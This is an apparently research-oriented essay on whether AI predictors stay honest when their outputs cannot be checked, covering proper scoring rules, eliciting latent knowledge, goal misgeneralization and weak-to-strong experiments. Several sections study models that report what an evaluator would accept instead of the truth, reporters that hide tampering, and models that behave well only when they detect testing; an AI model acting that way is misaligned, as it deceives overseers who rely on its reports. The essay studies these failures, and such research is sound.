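# Keeping a predictor faithful after its outputs can no longer be checked

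## How predictors are scored, and when scoring stops

A predictor is a system that takes a question and returns a probability or a predicted outcome. Weather models are predictors, and so are the language models that companies now use to forecast elections and prices. Developers train a predictor by comparing its predictions with what happened and adjusting it to shrink the gap. This works for checked questions, where someone compares the prediction with an observed answer. People often want a predictor most for unchecked questions, where nobody will make that comparison, such as how a policy will have turned out in fifty years or what a careful expert would conclude after a month of reading that no expert has time for. A predictor is faithful if it keeps reporting its best estimate of what its developers meant it to estimate, even when nobody will check.

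The best systems are now very good at questions whose answers can be checked. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several AI systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, treats parity on ordinary questions as settled and asks how performance declines on other kinds of questions.

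### Training on outcomes

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop that takes about a day. At 8:00 in the evening, the system gives a language model a batch of questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F. The model must search the web at least once before it gives a probability, and the system stores the whole transcript. At 8:30 the next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, scores the stored predictions, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make the kind of searching and reasoning that scored well more likely. After eight days, three small open models had become more accurate and better calibrated, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time.

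The scoring formula in that loop goes back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried about forecasters who study the scoring system instead of the weather and then announce something other than what they expect. He called this "hedging" or "playing the system". His remedy, in its modern form for a yes-or-no event, is the loss

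(p − y)²

where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose rain really is 70% likely:

| Reported probability | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The expected loss for 0.7 is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 0.9 does better on rainy days, which are most days, but the extra loss on dry days outweighs that gain. In general, if the real probability is q, the expected loss of reporting p is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is the uncertainty of the weather itself, which no report can remove. The second is the extra loss from reporting anything other than q.

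Plenty of reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. If the loss were the plain distance between p and y, reporting 0.7 would cost 0.42 on average and reporting 1.0 only 0.30, so the forecaster would do best by exaggerating. A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting its real probability, and it is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. (Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" and so gives doubled figures. With more than two possible outcomes the sum is still the usual form, with 2 as the worst possible score.)

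The developers train the predictor by searching for the parameters that minimize the average loss over n past questions, (1/n) Σ (p(xⱼ) − yⱼ)², where xⱼ is the j-th question with any evidence that came with it. Nobody observes the "real" 70%, but outcomes alone are enough, because over many questions the predictor that reports the real probabilities has the lowest average loss.

That guarantee covers only the score, and the training procedure can still distort what the predictor learns from it. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one such case. In a common procedure for training language models, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer earns reward for beating the group's average score. The standard version then divides that reward by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which for forecasts depends on which outcome happened. For large groups,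 this replaces each outcome's probability q(k) with one proportional to q(k)/(σₖ + ε), where σₖ is the spread of the scores when outcome k occurs and ε is a small constant. In the rain example, if the model's reports are scattered narrowly around 0.7, Brier losses vary less on rainy days than on dry ones, in a ratio of about 3 to 7, so training pushes the model toward about 0.84 instead of 0.70. In the paper's experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed which outcome the model ranked first, so a developer who looked only at the top answers would probably have missed the problem.

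A predictor's target is the quantity it actually estimates. Here the developers meant the target to be the probability of rain, but ordinary-looking arithmetic changed it.

### Familiar questions and unfamiliar ones

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, state the guarantee exactly. With a strictly proper score, the expected loss is lowest if and only if the predictor reports the true probability of the outcome given x, for almost every x under the distribution the questions are drawn from. If a kind of question has no chance of being drawn from that distribution, a predictor can therefore answer it in any way and still have the lowest possible expected loss.

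A predictor can make two kinds of error. The first occurs on new questions like those in training. It exists because the training set is finite, and developers can estimate it by holding back some questions and scoring the predictor on those. The second appears after a distribution shift, a change between the questions used in training and those asked in use.

A predictor can be accurate in the range where it was tested and wrong outside it. Suppose we fit a straight line to the curve y = x² using points with x between 0 and 1. With unlimited data, the best least-squares line is y = x − 1/6. It is never off by more than 1/6 in that range, and tests on any number of held-back points from the range would show the same accuracy. But at x = 3 the line gives about 2.8, while the true value is 9. More training points between 0 and 1 would not have reduced this error, and more test points there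 would not have revealed it.

The supply of checked questions in real training is narrow in much the same way. Han and colleagues' system keeps only questions that public evidence can settle and whose answers are expected within a day. Still, over five days an average of 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, and the system dropped them from training. Some answers were slow to appear on a website. Other questions concerned events that organizers had postponed or called off, and a model trained this way gets no feedback on such events. Han and colleagues regret the wasted computation, but the bias in the remaining questions seems at least as important.

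### Hidden facts, honesty and truth

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the example of a system that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The station has no instrument for sunshine, so sunshine is a latent variable, which means a fact that the person asking can infer but not observe. The temperature and rainfall reports contain some information about sunshine, so the system may estimate it rather well, but the developers have no record to score that estimate against. Whether a fact is latent depends on who is asking and when. Neptune was latent for astronomers who had inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846.

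A system is truthful if it reports what is true, and honest if it reports what it believes is most likely. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen are wrong and the referee follows them, the call is honest but false. A predictor that gives probabilities is honest if it reports the probability it has actually arrived at. Saying that a machine "believes" something can imply too much. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) suggests ascribing to a system the beliefs that predict its behavior where it acts competently and that correspond naturally to the computations behind that behavior. The discussion below requires no stronger sense of belief.

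Evans and colleagues favor truthfulness over honesty as a public standard, partly because a checker can compare a statement with the world without first deciding what a machine believes. That is a good reason when answers are checked, but when no one can make that comparison, the most anyone can ask for is honesty about the right target.

A proper scoring rule does not by itself keep a predictor honest on questions that go unchecked, because it rewards honesty only when someone scores the answer. Friedl and colleagues compare the situation to a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidders reveal what the object is worth to them, but only because the winner actually receives it. A predictor receives no score on an unchecked question, so its developers have to hope that the habit of honesty it formed under scoring continues.

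### Why a prediction goes unchecked

There are five reasons, and a single question can fall under several of them.

1. The answer comes too late. A couple of thirty ask whether their savings plan will cover their retirement.
2. Finding the answer costs too much. An editor asks whether every footnote in a 900-page manuscript is accurate, and nobody can spare the month it would take to look.
3. The condition never occurs. A driver asks whether the coast road would get the family there by six, and then takes the motorway.
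4. The fact is hidden. A host wonders whether a polite guest really enjoyed the dinner.
5. The forecast itself changes the outcome. A traffic app predicts a jam on the bridge, drivers read this and go another way, and the bridge stays clear.

The traffic app differs from the other cases because an outcome does arrive. But the drivers had seen the forecast, so we can't tell from the outcome whether the jam would have formed without it. This kind of forecast is called a self-affecting forecast.

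These obstacles vary in how hard they are to overcome. Someone could check a few of the editor's footnotes, and the pension question will be settled in time. But no amount of money would let anyone find out when the family would have arrived by the coast road. Some hidden facts can eventually be observed, as Galle did with his telescope, while the guest may never say. Many policy questions are harder to check than they look, because an observable question stands in for an unobservable one. Alexander's example is whether a Democratic win would hurt the economy. People can wait and see whether a bad economy follows a win, but a bad economy might also have caused the win. They can never observe the comparison they wanted, which is the same country with the other result.

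One response is to score forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' forecasts, which are available long before the event. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this method in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The hope, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains it, is that forecasters who expect each other to aim for accuracy will converge on the most accurate answer. In the first study, forecasters randomly assigned to this method were as accurate as those working under a proper scoring rule. That is encouraging, though the study could only establish it on questions that did resolve. Because the method scores forecasters against each other's forecasts instead of the event, predicting a mistake that the others share earns full marks.

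### Less accurate, or accurate about something else

A predictor can fail on unchecked questions in two ways. The first is that it may become less accurate. For example, the weather system learned its patterns in a cool country, so it may estimate rain badly in a much hotter one, but it would still be estimating rain.

A predictor may also stay capable but answer a different question. Suppose the station's wind gauge worked perfectly during training. A predictor that estimates whether the wind blew and one that estimates what the gauge will show would have given the same answers and earned the same scores. Now the gauge jams at "no wind", in a place where wind blows on 60% of days. The gauge predictor reports a 1% chance of wind every day. Measured against the actual wind, its expected Brier loss is about 0.59, far worse than the 0.24 of someone who knows only the 60% figure. If the developers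 score against the gauge instead, the gauge predictor's loss is 0.0001 and the loss of the person who says 60% is 0.36, so the check ranks the wrong predictor first.

Friedl and colleagues define this kind of failure, goal misgeneralization, to exclude plain incompetence. The system is fully capable in training and remains so in the new conditions, but at a different objective. In their example, a system learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every training label is right, the labels don't determine whether the system will later report which code is correct or which code the engineer would call correct. A predictor that reports what its evaluator would mark correct is called an evaluation simulator. The two kinds of report differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where the engineer most needs help.

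A changed target is harder to notice than lost accuracy. When a predictor is out of its depth, there are often signs even without answers to check against, because its estimates shift when a question is reworded or separately trained models disagree. These signs aren't reliable, since a model can be consistently and confidently wrong. A predictor with the wrong target may show neither sign, because its answers can be stable, mutually consistent and even well calibrated as predictions of the gauge reading. Retesting it on the old checked questions won't expose the problem either, because the two targets agree on them. A more capable model will probably handle the hotter country better, but capability alone doesn't determine which quantity it estimates. If it is predicting the gauge reading, more capability only makes those predictions more exact.

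## Why correct training scores do not settle what a predictor predicts

Suppose a developer trains a predictor on years of Alice's conversations until it predicts what she will say next very well. What people say depends on what they think, so the predictor has probably built up a fairly good representation of Alice's thoughts. The developer can score a predicted sentence by comparing it with what Alice says, but has no such record of what she is thinking. In 2020 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, called facts like these "inaccessible information". A model may learn them because they help it predict something else, but nobody has a reliable way to reward it for reporting them. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (Flint, 2020) lists more of Christiano's examples, each pairing an accessible fact with a less accessible one. People can check what a computer screen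 will show, but may not be able to check whether someone has broken into the computer. It is also easier to find out whether an argument convinces people than whether it is correct.

Flint gives the example of a civilization that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. Its astronomers record the planets' positions for a few hundred days and train a network that predicts them accurately far ahead. To learn why the planets move as they do, they also train the network to give a description in words with each prediction. They can check the predicted positions against the sky, but because they don't know the law of gravity, they can only reward the descriptions for being short and plausible, and a short, plausible description can still be wrong. Christiano uses the term "instrumental policy" (a policy is a rule for choosing outputs) for a system that gives whatever answer will score best,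 whether or not anyone can check it.

A commenter on Flint's essay doubted that the network would need to discover Newton's laws. The objection is fair, since astronomers predicted planetary positions for over a thousand years using Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles, which had no law of gravity. A predictor may fail to report a hidden fact because it never represented that fact. The arguments that follow assume that the predictor does represent the fact, and address whether training will make the predictor report it.

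Flint concludes that somebody has to look inside the model, because a reward computed from outputs alone cannot distinguish an honest description from a plausible one. Flint takes this as a reason to rely less on search, which means scoring many candidate systems and keeping the best, and more on design, which is how engineers make airplanes and toothbrushes. Christiano replied in the comments that designed AI systems perform much worse than those found by search, at least for now, so it makes sense to prepare for a world that uses search.

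### A predictor and a reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, using a large array of sensors and actuators. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and returns the footage that the camera would show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions that lead to the footage they like best. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people have to rely on the predicted footage. Under one plan, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place, so the predicted footage looks perfect. But the predictor could hardly have predicted this footage without representing the screen, so the information that people need is somewhere inside it.

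The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering it attempts is so clumsy that people can see what happened and label every answer correctly. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly when a stronger AI does something people can't see.

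Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. For simplicity, they assume that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayesian network, which is a set of variables with probabilities attached, joined by arrows that show which depend on which. The people's network has a variable for where the diamond is. The predictor's network may have no such variable, perhaps only variables for what occupies each point in space.

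- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the people's. It goes through the points in space, finds the one with the diamond, and reports whether that point is in the room.
- The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that.

On the easy cases people always reach the right conclusion, so both reporters give the same answers, and any loss computed from those answers is the same for both. But when the thief puts up the screen, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people made predictable mistakes when labeling the easy cases, the human simulator would get the better training score, because it would copy those mistakes.

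### Fixes and the cases that defeat them

Christiano and colleagues test ideas in a two-player game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which the method would produce a bad reporter. A single coherent situation, however unlikely, is enough to defeat the method, because they want one that keeps working however capable models become. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method is not guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in practice.

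One proposal is to improve the labels. A person operates the vault, exploits one of a hundred software flaws to fool the camera, and then labels the case, so the label is right even where an onlooker would have been fooled. A reporter that simulates the onlooker now loses points. But training could produce a reporter that simulates a very patient onlooker who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter gets every training case right, because each case uses a trick that a person could think of. It would still miss an attack that depends on physics no person understands. Better labels help by raising the standard of the evaluator that the reporter might end up simulating.

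Another proposal leaves the labels alone and changes what training minimizes, from the loss L to

L + λC

where C measures how complex the reporter is and λ sets how much complexity counts. If two reporters have the same L, the simpler one wins. At first sight this favors the direct translator, which needs only a kind of dictionary, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. However, the size of the human simulator depends only on people, whereas the dictionary grows with the distance between the predictor's concepts and theirs. If the predictor represents a room as atoms and fields, the rule for counting the people in it may be very long. For a large enough predictor, the human simulator could be the simpler of the two.

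Christiano and colleagues found a penalty on computing time harder to defeat, because the predictor has already done most of the computation needed to determine what happened, and the direct translator can reuse it. They left the penalty as an open line of research.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the organization that had published the vault story, offered prizes for new ideas and awarded them to 32 of the 197 proposals it received. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sorts the proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them. One proposal is to penalize reporters whose answers jump when the world has barely changed. Suppose a thief puts up the screen in one second, then on later attempts in half a second, a quarter, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the whole movement falls between two frames of the camera. Hardly anything in the room differs between the ninth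 attempt and the tenth, and the direct translator gives the same answer for both. The human simulator's answer flips, because a person would notice nothing on the tenth attempt, so the human simulator would be penalized.

Measuring how much the world has changed is difficult because the developers have only the predictor's internal state to go by, and a small change in that state may represent a large change in the world. For example, if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the single word "not" to one of them could mean the diamond has gone. The direct translator would then correctly give a very different answer and be penalized for it.

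Several entrants proposed training a model on a series of increasingly careful evaluators, H(1), H(2), up to H(N), and then asking it for the judgment of an evaluator far beyond N. As the Alignment Research Center points out, the model may learn to imitate an evaluator only a little better than H(N), which more sophisticated tampering could still fool. Labeling each example with its evaluator's number, n, makes that less likely, because the model has to reproduce each evaluator's particular mistakes. But if the developers ask for the judgment of evaluator one million, which no real process produced, the model may predict whatever would most likely accompany that label in its data. The most likely explanation for such a label might be an accident.

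*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a version of this idea to language models. The method trains a model on examples with oversight of varying quality, tells the model the quality for each one, and in deployment asks for the behavior an ideal evaluator would approve. In support, the paper cites evidence that models often contain relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. The earlier objection still seems to apply, because no training example came from an ideal evaluator and the model has to extrapolate to one.

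The problem may still be solvable. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that some method works even in the worst case.

### Honesty in a causal diagram

Friedl and colleagues replace the game with definitions and proofs. They draw the situation as a causal influence diagram, in which circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards. Arrows show what depends on what, and an arrow into a decision means the decision-maker has that information. In their weather example, arrows run from the sunshine to the instrument readings, from the readings to the system's answer, and from both the readings and the answer to the reward. No arrow runs from the sunshine to the reward, because the station doesn't record the sunshine.

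A variable is observable for a decision if it has an arrow directly into that decision, and latent otherwise. The system and its developers can have different observables. Even when a drone operator receives the same laser measurements as the drone's AI, the operator may be unable to read shapes from them. The AI can then estimate the shapes much better than the operator asking about them.

In this setting, a distribution shift replaces the probabilities attached to some of the variables, as when the station moves to a hotter country, and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that gives a policy for every possible shift, and call it robustly capable if each policy earns the highest possible expected reward. A predictor that only answers questions is an agent under this definition.

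To define honesty they use two diagrams, one for the world as it is and one for the world as the system models it. Let o be what the system observes and P_A the probabilities in its own model. The answer y to a question about Y is honest if

P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible answer y′.

So an honest answer is the system's best guess, and a truthful answer is the actual value of Y. This definition covers systems that give a single answer, unlike the forecasters in the previous section, which report probabilities.

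Developers usually can't reward honesty directly because they can't observe what a system believes, but they can reward truth when they know the answer. Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which rewarding truth and rewarding honesty are equivalent. The main condition is that the observations determine the answer, so that someone with a perfect model of the world would assign the true value a probability of 1.

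The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of the paper's authors. They showed that a system which does nearly as well as possible under every shift must have a nearly correct model of the world. Roughly, one could vary the probabilities gradually, note where the system changes its decision, and work backward from those points to the probabilities it is using. If the system never falls short of the best possible expected reward by more than δ, the probabilities in its model are off by at most e, which is some constant times δ. The true answer has a real probability of 1, so the system gives it at least 1 − e and gives any false answer at most e. If e is below one half, the true answer must be the system's best guess, so the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

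These conditions are demanding. The observations must completely determine the answer, which temperature and rainfall don't do for sunshine. The earlier theorem also requires that the system's answers affect nothing in the world that its reward depends on, which rules out self-affecting forecasts like the traffic app's. But rewarding true answers encourages honesty more widely, as long as the developers know the answers. If a system earns one point for a true answer and considers sunshine 70% likely, "sunny" earns 0.7 points on average and "not sunny" 0.3, so it does best by giving the answer it thinks is more likely. The remaining problem is how the system responds to questions whose answers the developers don't know.

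### Goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first formal definition of goal misgeneralization, which can occur even when training scores are correct. They trained an agent to run past obstacles to a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. It still avoided obstacles skillfully, so it had kept its abilities, but it behaved as if its goal had always been to go right. By their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent gets low reward in a new setting but its behavior looks more like pursuing some objective than like following an unoptimized routine.

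That definition belongs to reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends it to any learning system and adds a requirement that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to do the task. The paper assumes only that the model's behavior is consistent with a goal, not that the model represents one internally. In one example, a language model received ten sample dialogues. In each, the model asked the user for the values of two unknown quantities before evaluating an expression. It then received "6 + 2" and asked what 6 was. This behavior was consistent with a rule of always asking at least one question, and nothing in the ten samples contradicted that rule.

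Friedl and colleagues build their results on the same idea. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if, under every distribution used in training, exactly the same policies are best for both. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" are ambiguous as long as the coin is always at the right-hand end. Their Lemma 1 covers any training method that might output any agent that performs optimally in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and another that differs sharply from it outside training, such a method might output an agent that pursues the other objective.

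The proof of the lemma uses a hypothetical agent that is optimal for the wrong objective under every distribution, including those outside training. In training, whatever is best for the wrong objective is also best for the intended one, so the agent performs optimally there and the method might output it. Outside training, the agent performs very badly on the intended objective.

### A thousand snippets of code

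Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to their example of the engineer who labels computer code. The numbers here are invented. The engineer labels 1,000 snippets of code, of which 600 are correct and 400 have bugs that the engineer can see, and every label is right. After training, the system judges another 100 snippets, all with bugs so subtle that the engineer would pass every one. Compare a policy that reports whether the code is correct with one that reports what the engineer would say:

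| | Reports correctness | Reports the engineer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Training snippets judged correctly | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Subtle bugs caught | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Answers on those 100 that the engineer would mark right | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The training data do not favor either column. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to answer the last hundred questions, and all of them are compatible with a perfect training score. These two policies stand out only because each follows a rule that a learning system could plausibly learn.

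Theorem 5.2 covers this case. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and that the training method does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training. Under these assumptions, the method may output the evaluation simulator. The proof compares an objective that rewards the best guess about the truth with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. These objectives are ambiguous because the evaluator is always right in training, and they diverge because the evaluator would err elsewhere, so Lemma 1 applies.

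Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict. Suppose the engineer wrongly passed 10 of the 1,000 snippets, all with the same fault in how they handle leap years. The policy that reports correctness now scores 990, and the policy that reports the engineer's verdict scores 1,000. The theorem's conclusion is therefore stronger: every agent that performs optimally in training is dishonest, because on leap-year code the answer that earns the reward differs from the agent's best guess about the bug. The proof covers only the training conditions, so such an agent has to copy the engineer there but could in principle do anything on other kinds of code.

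A mistake is learnable in this sense if, given everything the system can see, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Random errors are not learnable, so if the engineer's ten errors followed no pattern, the predictor would still score best on average by giving the true answer. Random errors do affect a predictor that reports probabilities. If the engineer mislabels 1% of snippets at random, a predictor that is certain a snippet is correct gets its best expected Brier score by reporting 0.99, the probability that the engineer will label it correct. Small random errors therefore shift the reported probabilities only slightly, whereas predictable errors can reverse the answer.

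These theorems assume that the system and its developers share the same variables, so every question refers to something in the system's model. This makes the problem easier than it would be in practice, where a predictor's concepts may not match ours. Christiano and colleagues consider this possible mismatch a central part of the difficulty, and Friedl and colleagues leave it for later work. The theorems show that the problem remains even when the concepts match.

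### How much depends on "may"

Theorem 5.2 depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues define a training method as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might output either one. The assumption is thus partly about what developers know, and once it is granted, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The theorem shows that perfect labels are not enough to rule out the evaluation simulator. It does not establish how likely that outcome is, and it would hold whether training produced the simulator in nine runs out of ten or one in a billion.

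The paper's abstract contains a broader claim, that no feedback-based strategy is certain to produce an honest agent if it depends only on the agent's behavior. I think this goes further than the proof.

 

Feedback can depend only on behavior while the training algorithm still favors some solutions over others that behave identically in training.

Testing the finished model doesn't remove the uncertainty either. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if a model can detect signals that it is being tested, a finite set of behavioral tests cannot, in general, distinguish an aligned model from one that misbehaves only when those signals are absent.

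One can object that real training always favors some solutions over others, even when they score equally well. Shah and colleagues write that which of two equally good solutions emerges depends on the model's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others, and on chance effects such as the random starting values of its parameters. Langosco and colleagues found a strong tendency of this kind in an agent they had trained to find a yellow line in a maze. When they offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the yellow gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training had favored color over shape.

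This shows that training can consistently favor one solution over others that score equally well. That solution need not be the one the developers want, and in the coin game it was the wrong one. There are arguments both for and against expecting training to favor honest reporting. Christiano (2021), in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, reports that many machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect sufficiently capable models to generalize toward honest answers. They hope that what a model represents can be translated into words in some simple way, and that training will find it. Christiano gives two reasons for doubt. The labels may contain predictable errors, which the simulator can reproduce to score better. Also, a model that already predicts people for other purposes can reuse that machinery to predict their verdicts, while it might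 have to learn the translation from scratch.

For the reply to help, someone would have to show that training favors honest reporting in particular, and by enough to outweigh any errors in the labels. The penalty formula L + λC is a rough model of this. With perfect labels, L is the same for both policies, so even a slight preference for the honest one would be enough. With the ten leap-year mistakes, the simulator's error rate is lower by 0.01, so the honest policy's λC would have to be lower by more than 0.01. The preference would also have to persist as models grow. If Christiano and colleagues are right that translation can become more complex as a predictor's concepts move away from ours, an advantage measured in small models might shrink or reverse in larger ones.

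Developers can also try to change the training data so that the two solutions no longer get the same training score. This worked well in the coin game, where the agent became much more likely to go for the coin after Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. But a few distinguishing cases are not always enough. In a related maze game, the agent kept using location as a guide until the goal had varied over quite a large area. Distinguishing cases are also harder to produce for the code judge than for the coin game, where developers only have to move a coin. For the code judge, they need snippets that the engineer would get wrong but whose correct labels somebody knows, and such snippets are hard to find when the bugs are subtle.

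Another option is to design a training method that is not indifferent, for instance one that examines a model's internal computations as well as its answers. The Scientist AI proposal instead changes what the predictor learns to estimate, although Friedl and colleagues state that their results apply to it too.

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano (2021) argued that researchers could already start testing how strongly real models lean one way or the other. The basic design is to train a model on questions its evaluator can judge, then ask it questions that the evaluator would get wrong but the experimenters can answer. A model that fails has learned to simulate the evaluator, while one that passes may be honest or may be simulating someone as well informed as the experimenters. Those last two possibilities would differ only on questions that the experimenters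 can't answer either.

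## Experiments on whether models learn the truth or the grader's answer

The theorems of Friedl and colleagues leave open how often training produces an evaluation simulator. Experiments like those Christiano proposed can help answer this. The experimental results conflict, probably in large part because the setups differ.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a weak model in place of a fallible human. They fine-tuned (further trained) a GPT-4-level student model on the uncorrected answers of a GPT-2-level teacher, so the training rewarded the student for copying the teacher's mistakes. The student still outperformed the teacher and recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two models.

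*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists explanations theorists have since offered. The student may have more capacity than the teacher, or it may train under a heavier penalty for fitting every detail of the labels. Training may also stop before the student has fully learned the teacher's errors. If early stopping is what helps, longer training on the same labels would make the student worse. Burns and colleagues also found that students did better when they first trained on unlabeled material related to the task. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* takes this as evidence that a student can correct its teacher when it already has a clear concept of what the labels are about.

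*Trust Functions* (2026) notes, however, that students of weak teachers still fall short of models that learn from correct labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that the student often does worse than its weak teachers when the test questions differ in kind from the training questions. Their remedy learns how much weight to give each of several teachers, and it beat the alternatives by over 30% on the shifted tasks. It needs at least one reliable teacher, and the student would presumably still learn a fault that all the teachers share, like the engineer's mistakes about leap years.

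### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers could also label only the questions that people find easy, where the labels are reliable, and hope the model generalizes to hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that this often works. On hard questions, models trained on easy data sometimes did as well as models trained on hard data. The result held for seven measures of hardness, six of them human measures such as school grade.

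Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, got a much less encouraging result. They measured how hard questions are for language models instead of for people, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of getting the question right, and if β is 2 units higher than θ, the chance is about 12%. Kordi and colleagues estimated β for six sets of test questions from the published results of more than 4,000 models on each set, then split each set into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. They compared each fine-tuned model with the same model without the extra training.

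The gains were largest in neighboring groups and shrank with distance, and sometimes a model ended up below its baseline. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest group did well on other easy groups but got worse quickly in the harder half of the scale.

Much of the conflict with Hase and colleagues probably comes from different definitions of "easy". Kordi and colleagues found little correlation between human measures of difficulty and their own model-based measure, so a set of questions that people find easy contains many that models find hard. A model trained on such a set has already seen questions across most of the range of difficulty for models. The human measure seems more relevant for oversight, since people can label the questions they find easy, but the reassurance it provides doesn't extend to questions that are hard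 for both people and models.

The training method matters too. Kordi and colleagues used only plain supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes Qwen models trained on 802 of the simpler instances of a set of tasks. Plain supervised fine-tuning was the only method that did not improve their results on harder instances, and reinforcement learning generalized best.

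These studies measure ability more than honesty. A model that gets a hard exam question wrong may lack the knowledge to answer it correctly. To test whether a model has learned the truth but outputs something else, researchers have to create an incentive for a false answer.

### Looking for the answer inside the model

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained models to answer some questions falsely. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Every question mentioned either Alice or Bob, and the models learned to answer correctly for Alice and to follow a specific false rule for Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob's rule is to accept a sum if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one.

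The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. They trained each probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe could have learned to detect either the truth or the model's upcoming answer, because the two are the same on Alice's questions. Testing on Bob's questions, where they differ, shows which one the probe learned.

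The best kind of probe scored 0.79. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53 on those questions, and one that had learned the truth from Alice's scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best probe recovered about three quarters of the difference between those two scores, (0.79 − 0.53)/(0.87 − 0.53). So the models still represented much of the truth while answering falsely. However, probes on a model's later layers sometimes tracked its output instead of the truth. Mixing ten or more phrasings of each question also lowered the average share recovered across probes, from 63% to 41% on one model, Mistral 7B.

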